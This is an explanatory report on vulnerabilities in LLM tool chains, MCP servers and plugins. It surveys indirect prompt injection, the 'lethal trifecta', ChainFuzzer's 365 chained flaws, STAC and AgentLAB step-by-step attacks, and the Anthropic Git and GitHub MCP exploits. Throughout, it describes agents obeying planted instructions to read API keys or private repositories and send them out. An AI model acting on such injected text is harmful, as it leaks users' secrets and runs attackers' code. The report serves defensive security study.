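# Vulnerabilities in LLM applications from tool chains, plugins, model APIs and supporting libraries

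## How LLM applications call tools and what they trust

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file, query a database or send a message on its own. An LLM application connects the model to ordinary software, so that the model's text can trigger operations like these. Examples include a chatbot that searches the web, a coding assistant inside an editor, and a support agent with access to order records. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in the model, in the ordinary software and, quite often, in how the two are connected.

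Most LLM applications have the same few parts. The model runs on an inference server, software that loads it into memory and answers requests to it. A developer either operates that server or pays a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access through a hosted API, which sends every prompt to the company's machines. A tool is a software function that the model can request by name, with arguments, such as searching the web, reading a file or running a query. The orchestrator is the program that shows the tools to the model, reads its requests, runs them and returns the results. Most developers build the orchestrator on a framework, a library of ready-made code for prompts, tools and memory. A plugin is a packaged set of tools or instructions, often from a third party, that a user or developer adds to the application.

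### The tool-call loop

The model gets its knowledge of the available tools from text. For each tool, the orchestrator puts three things in front of the model: a name, a description in plain language, and an argument schema, which is a formal list of the inputs that the tool accepts. Together these make up the tool metadata. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data, fixes one format for the exchange. The chapter of its specification on the subject, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather tool as its example, and the loop runs like this:

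1. The orchestrator sends the model the user's question about the weather in New York, along with the metadata of a tool named "get_weather".
2. The model produces a structured call in place of an answer: the tool's name, and "New York" as the location.
3. The orchestrator reads the call and has the tool run.
4. The result (72°F, partly cloudy) goes back to the model as more text, and the model runs again on the longer text.

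The model may then answer the user or request another tool. Errors from failed calls return by the same route. The specification recommends that applications show the model the error message so that it can correct its arguments and retry. Error messages are therefore another way for outside text to reach the model.

This loop does not require a person. The specification recommends that a human be able to refuse any call, and that the application show the user a call's arguments before sending them to the server. Both recommendations use "should", which in a standards document allows implementers to do otherwise.

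Tool metadata also deserves some suspicion. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that the model picks tools by their descriptions, which are free text that the protocol does not validate. Whoever writes a description can steer the model, and researchers call it tool poisoning when an attacker does this. A tool's developer can also attach flags, such as one marking the tool as read-only, but a March post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes all of these flags as hints. An application that skips the approval prompt because a tool is flagged as read-only is relying on the developer's unverified claim.

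### Who controls the data in one ordinary request

Suppose an assistant has a web search tool, a file reader and an email tool, and a user types, "Find the dates of the spring trade fair, check them against my travel notes, and draft an email to Anna suggesting a day to meet."

| Step | Text that enters or leaves the model | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tool metadata | The developer, and the author of each plugin |
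| Request | The user's sentence | The user |
| Search call | Search terms | The model, working from the text so far |
| Search result | Text from web pages | Anyone who can publish a page that the search returns |
| File call | The path of the notes file | The model, with the web text now in its context |
| File result | The travel notes | The user, plus the author of anything the user pasted into them |
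| Email call | Recipient, subject and body | The model, working from everything above |

Once a search result arrives, a stranger's text is in the same context as the user's request, and it normally stays there for every later call. That text can influence values that look like the model's own choices, such as a file path or a recipient's address.

*SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output the application must validate before anything executes. It also counts the model's weights among the components that the whole system's security rests on. These positions are consistent because an attacker can steer the model's output without tampering with its weights.

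### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Older software largely solved a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that LLMs have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens before it, whether they came from the system prompt, the user's request or a stranger's web page.

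Developers label the text that chat models receive with role tags, which mark the system prompt, the user's words, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. Training teaches the model to give some roles more authority than others, and the model is supposed to use tool output as information without following instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags have this effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell which tag surrounded a passage. Because the wording never varied, the probe could only learn the effect of the tags.

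They then ran the probe on an ordinary conversation about gardening. With correct tags, it assigned the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with no tags and 85% with every passage tagged as the user's words. Writing style alone produced the internal signal that the tags are meant to produce, and it outweighed the tags when the two conflicted. Confusion about roles also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes, from an engineering perspective, that delimiters and role labels are useful practice but not a hard security boundary.

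In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*. Most earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing, but they showed that the attacker did not have to take part in the conversation. In one of their tests, Microsoft's Bing Chat read the page open in the user's browser, and invisible text on that page changed the model's behaviour. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

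Model developers have since trained their models to resist injections, with real success, but application developers still cannot assume that an injection will fail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

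On a newer benchmark that grew out of the competition, attacks succeed less often against the best models, but the differences between those models are still large. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 2.0% of the time against that model and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap calls for some caution because Anthropic is comparing its own product with a rival's. Another test in the system card probably matters more to application developers. An automated attacker tuned on earlier models had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, against Opus 5 without its additional safeguards. Only 0.56% of the attempts worked, but at least one worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. A low success rate per attempt gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying, though in a real deployment repeated failures also make it more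 likely that somebody notices.

### The confused deputy, and the path from source to sink

The assistant is in the position of what computer security has long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who has none. David C prefers to class prompt injection as a confused deputy problem rather than group it with SQL injection, although he notes that developers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas an LLM is "inherently confusable". He advises designers to ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call, and to limit the damage that could result.

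The trade-fair assistant can read the user's files because the user can, so the author of a web page, who has no such access, needs the assistant to read them. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with similar tools. A user asks for recent social media posts about a conference, and one of the posts contains instructions addressed to AI assistants. Following them, the model calls the file reader on a configuration file that holds API keys (the passwords programs use to identify themselves to online services), then calls the email tool to send the contents to the attacker. The attacker needs somewhere to publish text and an inbox to receive the keys, and gets them without directly accessing the user's machine. If the application runs tool calls without asking the user, the user sees only the search results.

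Zhao and colleagues describe a tool chain, a sequence of tool calls in which a later call uses what an earlier one returned or stored. Security analysts trace the chain from its source, where attacker-influenced data enters, to its sink, the operation where that data does harm. Here the source is the post and the sink is sending the email. Other sinks run commands or code, with more serious results.

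Some paths also have a carrier, which is a file, database record, index or cache that holds data between tool calls. Suppose the trade-fair assistant had saved a summary of the search results, including the hidden instructions, in the travel notes, and the user had opened those notes in a new session a week later. The notes would be the carrier, and the log of the second session would contain no web search.

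Whether a user can review a tool's action depends largely on how the tool is configured. If an email tool can only save drafts, the user has to send the message and can check the recipient's address first. If the tool also has permission to send, data can pass from source to sink without anyone checking it.

### Hosts, clients and servers in MCP

MCP makes tools like these easy to collect. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, either on the user's own computer or over the internet. Inside the host, a separate client handles the connection to each server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces security policy and handles user consent, and no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server.

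This isolation is useful, but it ends at the host, which combines the output of every server into one context for the model. A web page from the search server can therefore influence a call to the file server, even though the two servers never communicate directly. Zhao and colleagues regard this as one of two root causes of the attack they describe. The other is that MCP has no fine-grained way to limit a tool to what the current task requires. For example, a file reader that a user installed for travel notes can usually open the configuration file as well.

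A July 2026 revision of the standard removed the session that earlier versions kept between client and server. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement, a server that has to store something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call. The project prefers this because the model can see the identifier and use it across tools. But the identifier is also ordinary text in a context that strangers can write to. The specification therefore advises servers that can identify their callers to check the caller's authorisation on every call, and not to accept the identifier as proof of it.

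### Code flaws, unsafe combinations and malicious parts

Vulnerabilities in LLM applications have three quite different origins, and the remedy depends on which one is at work.

A code flaw is a mistake in one component's code. Shen and colleagues cite one in mcp-remote, a package that connects applications to remote MCP servers. During login, the server supplies a web address, which the package handled so carelessly that a malicious server could use it to run commands on the user's computer. A package's maintainer can fix such a mistake, and users can install the corrected version.

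The mcp-remote flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-6514. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each publicly known vulnerability a year and a number, so that vendors and administrators can be sure they are discussing the same one. Each record describes the flaw and lists the affected product and versions. Most records also come with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9.0 and above is critical. The score rises if an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, needs no account and no help from the user, and can do more damage. Advisories usually print the base score, which does not reflect how a given organisation has set up the software, a serious omission for tools whose danger depends on what else the model can reach.

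A combination of tools can be unsafe even when no single tool is faulty. Zhao and colleagues assume in their analysis that every component is secure in isolation, and the attack still works, because one model controls a tool that reads strangers' text, a tool that reads private files and a tool that sends messages. The fix is to remove a tool, narrow a permission or require a person to approve the last step, since there is no faulty code to correct. Such combinations also fit poorly into the CVE catalogue, which records vulnerabilities by product and version. A vendor that ships the whole combination as one product may receive a CVE identifier for it, but a user who assembles the same combination from separate plugins will find no entry to look up. CVE counts therefore understate this risk.

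A malicious component is a plugin, tool, library or model file that somebody built or altered to do harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a calculator plugin that does arithmetic until certain prompts appear, then acts with all the assistant's permissions. The plugin's code may contain no bugs, because it does what its author intended. The user has to detect and remove it, then replace any passwords or keys it could have read.

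One attack can involve more than one of these. The mcp-remote flaw could be exploited only when a user connected to a malicious server. Updating the package fixes the flaw, but if the user stays connected to that server, its tool descriptions and results still reach the model.

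## Tool chains that end in a dangerous operation

Some tool chains end by running a command, executing code or changing a database. An attacker may be able to misuse this final operation indirectly by influencing something that an earlier tool returns or stores, if the attacker's data survives the steps in between.

Data passes between tools in two ways. In a direct dependency, a later tool takes part of an earlier tool's output as its argument, as when a search tool returns a web address and the model passes it to a download tool. In a carried dependency, the earlier tool saves data in a carrier, such as a file or a database record, and a later tool reads or runs it. Carried dependencies are harder to spot in a log because the second call may contain only a file name, while the attacker's data is inside the file.

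### Finding, saving and running a patch

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, describe an assistant whose user asks it to find a patch, a piece of code that corrects a bug. The assistant has four tools and uses them in order:

1. A search tool returns pages that claim to fix the bug.
2. A download tool fetches a file from one of those pages, using the address in the search result.
3. A file-writing tool saves the downloaded text as a script.
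4. A code-running tool takes the script's path and executes it.

The first three steps are linked directly, and the saved script carries the data into the fourth. Each step is a sensible response to the user's request, and a programmer might do much the same by hand. But if an attacker published the page, the attacker's code runs on the user's machine with the assistant's permissions.

This attack can work without indirect prompt injection because the computer executes the script, which need not contain any instructions to the model. Training a model to ignore instructions in tool output is therefore of limited help. The model might recognise malicious code if it examined the script first, but nothing in the chain requires it to.

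Testing the tools one at a time would also miss the problem, because a search tool has to return strangers' pages to be useful and a code runner has to run code. The developer could run scripts in an isolated environment or make the application ask the user before the fourth step, but that approval gives little protection unless the user reads the script.

### How ChainFuzzer searches for dangerous chains

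Fuzzing is an established way to find software flaws by feeding a program many varied inputs and watching for failures. Wu and colleagues adapted it to tool chains and tried it on 20 open-source agent applications and frameworks, including AutoGPT, LangChain and OpenClaw. Each had at least 2,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and together they offered 998 tools.

ChainFuzzer first scans each tool's source code for sinks, which are functions that run commands, execute code, send network requests, fill in templates or query databases. It then traces backward through the code to see whether the tool's inputs can affect what those functions receive. A tool that always runs the same fixed command does not count as a sink tool. ChainFuzzer found 199 sink tools.

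For each sink tool, ChainFuzzer looks for other tools that could supply it with data. It links two tools if the output of one fits an input of the other, or if one can store content that the other can read or run. This produces many sequences that nobody would use, such as a document summariser followed by a tool that creates a database index, so a language model discards those that do not form a plausible task. This left 2,388 candidate chains. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found every link correct in 183.

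A candidate chain shows only that data could flow from one end to the other. The agent still has to make the calls in the right order, and agents often fail to. ChainFuzzer writes a request that asks for the steps in sequence, runs the agent, and records every call with its arguments and result. When the agent strays from the chain, a language model compares the record with the intended sequence and looks for the cause. For example, no earlier step may have created a file that a later one needs, or the agent may have stopped to ask for approval. ChainFuzzer edits the relevant part of the request and tries again until the agent completes the chain five times in a row or the budget runs out. It produced stable requests for 2,213 of the 2,388 chains.

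On the 200-chain sample, the agent completed the whole chain in 27.05% of runs with the first version of a request and in 95.45% with the repaired version. The low starting figure is mildly reassuring, since an attacker with a single attempt may fail because the agent picks another tool or forgets a file. But it also means that a tester who tries a chain once and sees no harm has learned very little about whether the chain is dangerous.

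Once ChainFuzzer has a stable request, it plants a test input in the user's message or in content that a tool retrieves, and monitors the sink. If the model refuses the input, ChainFuzzer retries with disguised versions. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities with these retries and 132 without them, so a simpler test would miss many flaws that remain despite the models' refusals.

### What the 365 vulnerabilities consist of

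The 365 vulnerabilities affect 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (83%) need more than one tool. The split by type of sink is as follows.

| Operation at the end of the chain | Attack from the user | Attack from outside content | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running an operating-system command | 82 | 39 | 121 | 33.2% |
| Sending a request to an internal address | 44 | 53 | 97 | 26.6% |
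| Executing program code | 53 | 26 | 79 | 21.6% |
| Running an altered database query | 29 | 16 | 45 | 12.3% |
| Evaluating an attacker's template | 17 | 6 | 23 | 6.3% |
| All | 225 | 140 | 365 | 100% |

The second row is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses, often one inside a private network. It is the only type that outside content triggered more often than users did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to agents taking web addresses from the pages they retrieve. The last row covers templates, which programs use to generate pages and messages. Some template systems execute expressions in the text, which an attacker who can write the template can exploit.

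The 365 vulnerabilities involve only 199 sink tools, so many of the vulnerabilities must be different routes to the same operation. Developers could close several routes with one repair at the sink, for example by replacing a tool that accepts any command with one that fills checked values into a fixed command. Wu and colleagues recommend limits of this kind, together with tracking where each piece of data came from.

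ChainFuzzer also applied a looser test for success to commands, the largest group, than to other sinks. It counted a command if attacker-influenced text reached the function that runs it, but counted code, templates and database queries only if it detected an effect. Some of those 121 commands might have failed, or run inside a sandbox where they could do little. The paper lists no CVE identifiers for its findings, so the count is based on the researchers' own tests.

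Still, the search took only 68 hours on one Apple computer for all 20 applications, and it found the first vulnerability in an application after about 19 minutes on average. Anyone can download the source code of these applications, so an attacker could run a similar search.

### Which deployments a malicious user threatens

Users triggered 225 of the vulnerabilities, and whether these matter depends on where the agent runs. Someone who runs an agent on their own laptop, with their own permissions, gains nothing by tricking it into executing a command they could have typed themselves. But if a company hosts the agent for its customers, a chain of this kind may let them run commands on the company's server and send requests into its internal network, which they should not be able to do. The same applies to a shared assistant in an office chat if it has wider access than some of the people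 who can message it.

The 140 vulnerabilities triggered by outside content matter whether the agent runs on a user's laptop or as a hosted service, because the attacker and the user are different people. Even in these cases, ChainFuzzer wrote the requests that led the agent to call each chain of tools. The results show that the chains can be exploited, but they do not measure how often an ordinary user would ask for the same sequence of steps.

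All the agents in the study ran on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, while ChainFuzzer used GPT-4o, from May 2024. Agents running on a newer model might refuse more of the attacks, but ChainFuzzer would probably also find more chains if its own model were newer, as Wu and colleagues expect.

### Anthropic's Git server and a second server that writes files

ChainFuzzer tested each application's own tools. MCP users can also create a dangerous chain by installing two servers together. This happened with two servers that Anthropic published as official examples of the protocol.

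One of them works with Git, the program that most developers use to record changes to a project. The server lets an assistant inspect the history of a repository (a project folder under Git's control), compare versions and record new changes. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws in it. Cyata sells security software for AI agents and has an interest in such findings, but the public advisories confirm the flaws. An attacker could exploit all three through indirect prompt injection, for instance by placing instructions in a project's README file.

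The first flaw, CVE-2025-68145, let tool calls bypass a startup option meant to confine the server to one repository. The server never checked the repository named in each call against that option, so a call could reach any repository on the machine that the server had permission to open. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), an entry in a public advisory database, gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1, while The Hacker News (2026) lists it at 7.1.

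In CVE-2025-68143, the tool that creates new repositories accepted any folder. Once a folder is a repository, the server's other tools work on it, so an attacker could have the assistant convert a folder of login keys and then read the keys into the model's context. Sending the keys to the attacker would require another tool. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) scores this flaw at 8.8, the highest of the three.

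In CVE-2025-68144, two tools passed the model's arguments straight to Git's command line. Git treated any argument that looked like an option as one, and one of its options writes output to a file. An attacker could use that option to overwrite files, usually leaving them empty. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) rates the vulnerability at 7.1.

None of the three flaws lets an attacker run code. Cyata needed a way to write files with chosen contents to do that, and used Anthropic's Filesystem server, which lets an assistant read and write files. Many code editors have a similar ability built in.

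The combination works because a setting in a repository's configuration file can make Git run a command whenever it processes certain files. The Git server could create a repository and trigger that processing, but writing the setting required the Filesystem server, which could not make Git act on it. The Filesystem server also could not mark a file as executable, which ruled out the first method that Cyata considered.

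When both servers are installed, the Git server can create a repository in a folder where the Filesystem server has permission to write. The Filesystem server then adds the setting to the repository's configuration file and writes a script. When the assistant uses the Git server to stage a file, a routine operation, Git runs the attacker's command. The command reaches Git through the configuration file, and the staging call itself has no suspicious arguments.

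The fixes to the Git server break this chain. Its developers removed the tool that creates repositories, since the server was only meant for existing ones. They also added a check that each requested path lies inside the permitted repository, and another that rejects arguments that look like options. But Git still applies the settings in its configuration files, so a similar attack may still be possible if the Filesystem server can write to the permitted repository's configuration. Cyata advises users to install the update and review which servers they run together.

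Disclosure took almost six months. Cyata reported the missing path checks on June 24, 2025, and the report was marked "informative" a day later, meaning Anthropic had not accepted it as a vulnerability. Cyata's researchers kept looking for a more serious effect, and on July 6 they sent a second report showing that files could be overwritten and code executed. Anthropic reopened the case on July 24 and accepted it on September 10. The CVE identifiers followed on December 17. The first response is understandable if the reviewers judged the Git server by itself, but it shows that a flaw can look minor until it is combined with a second tool.

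The sources disagree about when the fixes arrived. Cyata dates them to December 17, and Arghire, in *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure*, also places all three in December. According to GitLab, the repository-creating tool was removed earlier, in version 2025.9.25. Either way, users need version 2025.12.18 or later, because earlier versions lack the other two fixes.

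Cyata published its findings on January 20, 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reported that day. There is no sign that anyone used the flaws before then. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the official record, includes an assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that lists exploitation as "none" on December 18, and TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* mentions no reported attacks. This evidence is weaker than it would be for a web server flaw, because an attack would leave a series of ordinary-looking tool calls on a developer's own machine.

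### Requests that look harmless one at a time

In the Git case, an outsider plants the attack. Two other studies treat the user as the attacker and test whether a model detects that a series of requests is leading to a dangerous operation.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an important document in a company's file store. The user asks the agent to compress the document to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and finally to clear out old archives. The last request destroys the only remaining copy. An approval system that checks each call separately would probably allow all three.

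The researchers, from AWS AI Labs and UC Berkeley, generated such sequences automatically. One language model plans two to six tool calls, only the last of which is harmful. Another runs them in a simulated environment, such as a bank or an office, and corrects any that fail. A third writes user messages that would naturally lead to the earlier calls. The agent under test then receives a conversation in which those calls have already been made, and an attacking model has up to three turns to persuade it to make the last one.

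Across 483 cases and eight models, the final step succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. Seven of the models were above 90%: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Mistral Small 3.2. The eighth, Magistral Small, reached 77.8%, which the researchers attribute partly to a lack of skill, because it sometimes failed to complete the harmful task even when it had not refused. All eight models date from July 2024 to June 2025, so even the newest is about 16 months old as of October 2026.

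The average probably exaggerates how much the chain itself contributes. On a subset of 390 cases, Li and colleagues also asked for the harmful final step in a single message, without the earlier conversation. That worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full method. The sequence helped, but these agents would have carried out most of the harmful steps without it.

The attacker also had several advantages. The planning model had information about the tools, the stored data and the environment's starting state, and the earlier conversation was invented. An attacker with a stolen account, or with access to software that accepts a saved chat history, might manage something similar, but many attackers could not. GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they succeeded, and the researchers have not yet checked its judgments against human ones.

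In a smaller experiment closer to real conditions, Li and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 to working MCP servers for files and web browsing, and the attacker saw only the tool descriptions. On 32 tasks, attacks with prepared chains succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for attacks that the attacking model improvised. Prepared chains succeeded much less often than in the simulations, but their advantage over improvised attacks was proportionally larger. Both percentages are imprecise because the experiment used so few tasks and only one model.

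Extra instructions in the agent's system prompt did not stop the attacks. The instruction that worked best at first told GPT-4.1 to weigh harms against benefits over the whole conversation before each tool call. It cut the attack success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but the rate rose back to 86.7% by the third attempt. Guidelines drawn from earlier attacks on the same environments were more effective in the end, with a final attack success rate of 78.1%.

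Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested newer models with a benchmark of 644 cases covering five kinds of extended attack, including tool chaining. Its method builds on STAC, allows up to 20 turns per attack and adds a step that rewrites messages when progress stalls. The researchers also confirmed that GPT-5.1, acting as a monitor, consistently refused the malicious tasks when given them in full. This check improves on STAC, where many of the final requests succeeded without any chain.

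The table gives the share of tool-chaining attacks that succeeded with no defence, with a safety reminder in the system prompt, and with Llama Guard, a separate model that screens messages for harmful content.

| Model | Released | No defence | Safety reminder | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | April 2025 | 96.3% | 81.5% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 95.9% | 61.2% | 49.0% |
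| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 94.1% | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 90.4% | 76.0% | 66.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |

Newer models did not do noticeably better than older ones, apart from Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model resisted every attempt to inject a malicious task through tool output. But 27.2% of attacks succeeded when a user tried to persuade it to do the whole malicious task, and 73.3% succeeded when the user split the task into separate tool calls. The comparison is imperfect because the persuasion attacks had only seven turns, but it suggests that a model that resists injected instructions can still carry out a harmful task when a user requests it step by step.

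Many of these chains must have contained at least one message that looked suspicious by itself. Llama Guard, which filters harmful messages, should have little effect on a series of innocent ones, yet it roughly halved the attack success rate for three of the six models and cut it by more than a quarter for the other three. In one demonstration published by Jiang and colleagues, the dangerous material is plainly visible in the text that the user asks the agent to save. In such cases the agent fails to examine the content it is handling, which is a simpler fault than failing to foresee the effect of a sequence, and easier to screen for. Even with the filter, between 46.7% and 66.5% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

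## Tool chains that leak private data

An attacker who wants someone's files does not need to run code on their machine. An assistant can hand the files over with tools that all work as intended, once it has read the attacker's text. Zhao and colleagues divide such a theft into three phases:

1. The assistant calls a tool for a legitimate task, such as searching the web or reading email, and the result contains instructions that an attacker planted (indirect prompt injection).
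2. The model follows those instructions and calls another tool, which reads private data into its context. The data could be a local file or a chat history.
3. The model copies the data into the arguments of a tool that can reach the internet, and the call delivers it to the attacker.

A malicious plugin could steal the same data by itself, but in this pattern nobody has to install anything malicious.

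In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) explains that these thefts are possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote the essay largely for users, because people who add tools from different sources can combine all three without noticing. An email tool that can both read and send messages provides all three by itself, since anyone can write to the inbox.

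Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. For instance, if the assistant cannot send data out, the model may still open a private file, but the contents stay in the conversation. Even with all three present, an attack may fail. Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an assistant, but later tests suggest that the ease depends heavily on the model.

### How common the necessary tools are

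Zhao and colleagues searched public MCP servers for tools that could serve in each phase. As in their example of the stolen API keys, the attacker has only a place to publish text and a place to receive the data. The attacker cannot break into the host, the model or any MCP server, cannot intercept traffic between them, and does not know which files or tools the victim has. The attacker can steal only what the victim's host application can reach.

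The researchers collected servers from two online directories and a list on GitHub. They kept those that a user can start directly with npx or uvx, two common launchers for JavaScript and Python packages. This left 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools, which they classified in two stages.

In the first stage, a language model read the descriptions and argument schemas of all the tools on a server and marked any that seemed to read outside text, read private data or send data out. Three people checked its labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage flagged 5,666 tools.

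Tool descriptions can be wrong, so in the second stage the researchers ran the flagged tools in real host applications such as Cursor, using requests that named the tool to call. Where they could, they planted fake secrets and test pages, then checked the logs to see whether the tool had fetched, read or sent them. They confirmed 1,062 of the flagged tools (8.7% of all tools) on 370 servers (27.2% of all servers).

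| What the tool can do | Example | Tools | Servers | Type of server where it is most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read outside text | Web page fetcher | 487 | 128 | Social media (27.8% of such servers) |
| Read private data | Local file reader | 406 | 155 | Development and testing (29.1%) |
| Send data out | Email sender | 190 | 96 | Communication and email (37.0%) |

Nineteen tools appear in more than one row, and two of them appear in all three rows. One of those two runs any command it receives, so it can fetch a page, read a file and upload the contents.

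The 27.2% includes servers without a flaw, since a file reader has to read files. Only two servers offered all three capabilities, so stealing data will usually require tools from several servers.

The census probably misses some usable tools, because the drop from 5,666 tools to 1,062 includes some that the researchers could not test properly. About 30% of the servers required accounts that they could not easily get, and others needed a database or desktop application, or failed to run. The labels are not perfect either. The paper's breakdown counts nine tools on a Hacker News server as able to send data and none as reading outside text, but its discussion describes the same server as a source of outside text.

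### From available tools to a working theft

A theft succeeds only if one user has suitable tools for all three phases, the model obeys the planted text, and nobody refuses the calls. Zhao and colleagues tested this with ten chains built from popular tools. They made nine by pairing tools from different servers at random, and took the tenth entirely from a Microsoft 365 server.

The researchers ran the chains in Cursor, with its default choice of model and tool calls approved automatically. The user's request was harmless, such as asking the assistant to fetch a web page, but the researchers had put instructions in the content it would read. They counted a run as a success only if the private data reached the intended receiver.

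The paper emphasises that nine of the ten chains worked at least once in ten attempts. Across all 100 attempts, the data leaked 36 times. The most reliable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent a Gmail message, worked eight times out of ten. The chain that never worked was meant to take items from a work-planning board and publish them as a folder name in an online record collection. The researchers attribute that failure to how unrelated the tools are.

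These figures describe what happens after the assistant has opened the attacker's page. The planted text also directed the model to the specific tools in the chain. An attacker who knew nothing about the victim's setup would have to write more general instructions, which would probably succeed less often.

A second experiment took the most reliable chain and varied the model, the host application and the wording of the attack. Each combination ran five times. Adding up the runs for each named model gives these totals:

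| Model | Runs in which data leaked |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model behaves similarly in different applications, and most of the models did. But the software around the model seems to matter too, because nine of GPT-4.1's twelve leaks happened in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and none happened in two of the other four applications.

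The two newest models resisted every attempt, but the attempts used only three fixed wordings. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which participants could keep revising their attacks, and all 13 models failed some of the time.

Automatic approval, a common setting, also made the thefts easier. According to Anthropic usage figures that Zhao and colleagues cite, about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users let the agent run without asking for approval.

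### The GitHub server and the public issue

A single connection can be enough to leak private data if the service behind it holds both public and private material. GitHub stores code in public and private repositories, and its official MCP server lets an assistant work with every repository the user's access token covers. The census probably missed this server because GitHub wrote it in Go and the researchers collected only packages for the JavaScript and Python launchers.

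Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 26, 2025) describes how an outsider could use the GitHub MCP server to reach private repositories. The attack starts with an issue, which is a bug report or comment that anyone can post on a public repository. The researchers used a repository for a simple Pac-Man game and posted an issue there that contained instructions. Then, acting as the repository's owner, they asked Claude Opus 4 in Claude Desktop to look at the open issues.

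The model read the planted issue and followed its instructions to access the owner's private repositories. It then opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. Anyone could read the pull request, which contained the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the attack works only if the user has chosen to allow all calls or approves them without reading. Invariant Labs says many people choose to allow them all. The company sells monitoring tools for agents and has a reason to stress the danger, but its account of the mechanism is easy to check against what GitHub's tools do. Willison called the combination a lethal trifecta in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a short comment posted the same day.

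The researchers demonstrated the attack on repositories they had set up. Shen and colleagues list it as a real-world incident in which attackers planted malicious files, but Invariant Labs' own report mentions no real victims.

No faulty code caused the leak, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix it by patching its server. It advised users to give an assistant access only to the repositories a task requires. It also proposed a rule that would confine each session to one repository, a simple form of the information-flow control that some defences apply more generally. Under that rule, the assistant could still read the planted issue but could not then open a private repository.

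GitHub has since made the attack harder but has not removed the underlying problem. In August, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted MCP server would scan tool calls to public repositories for passwords and keys, and block any call that contained one unless the user chose to proceed. The scan would not catch other private information, such as a salary or a plan to move abroad.

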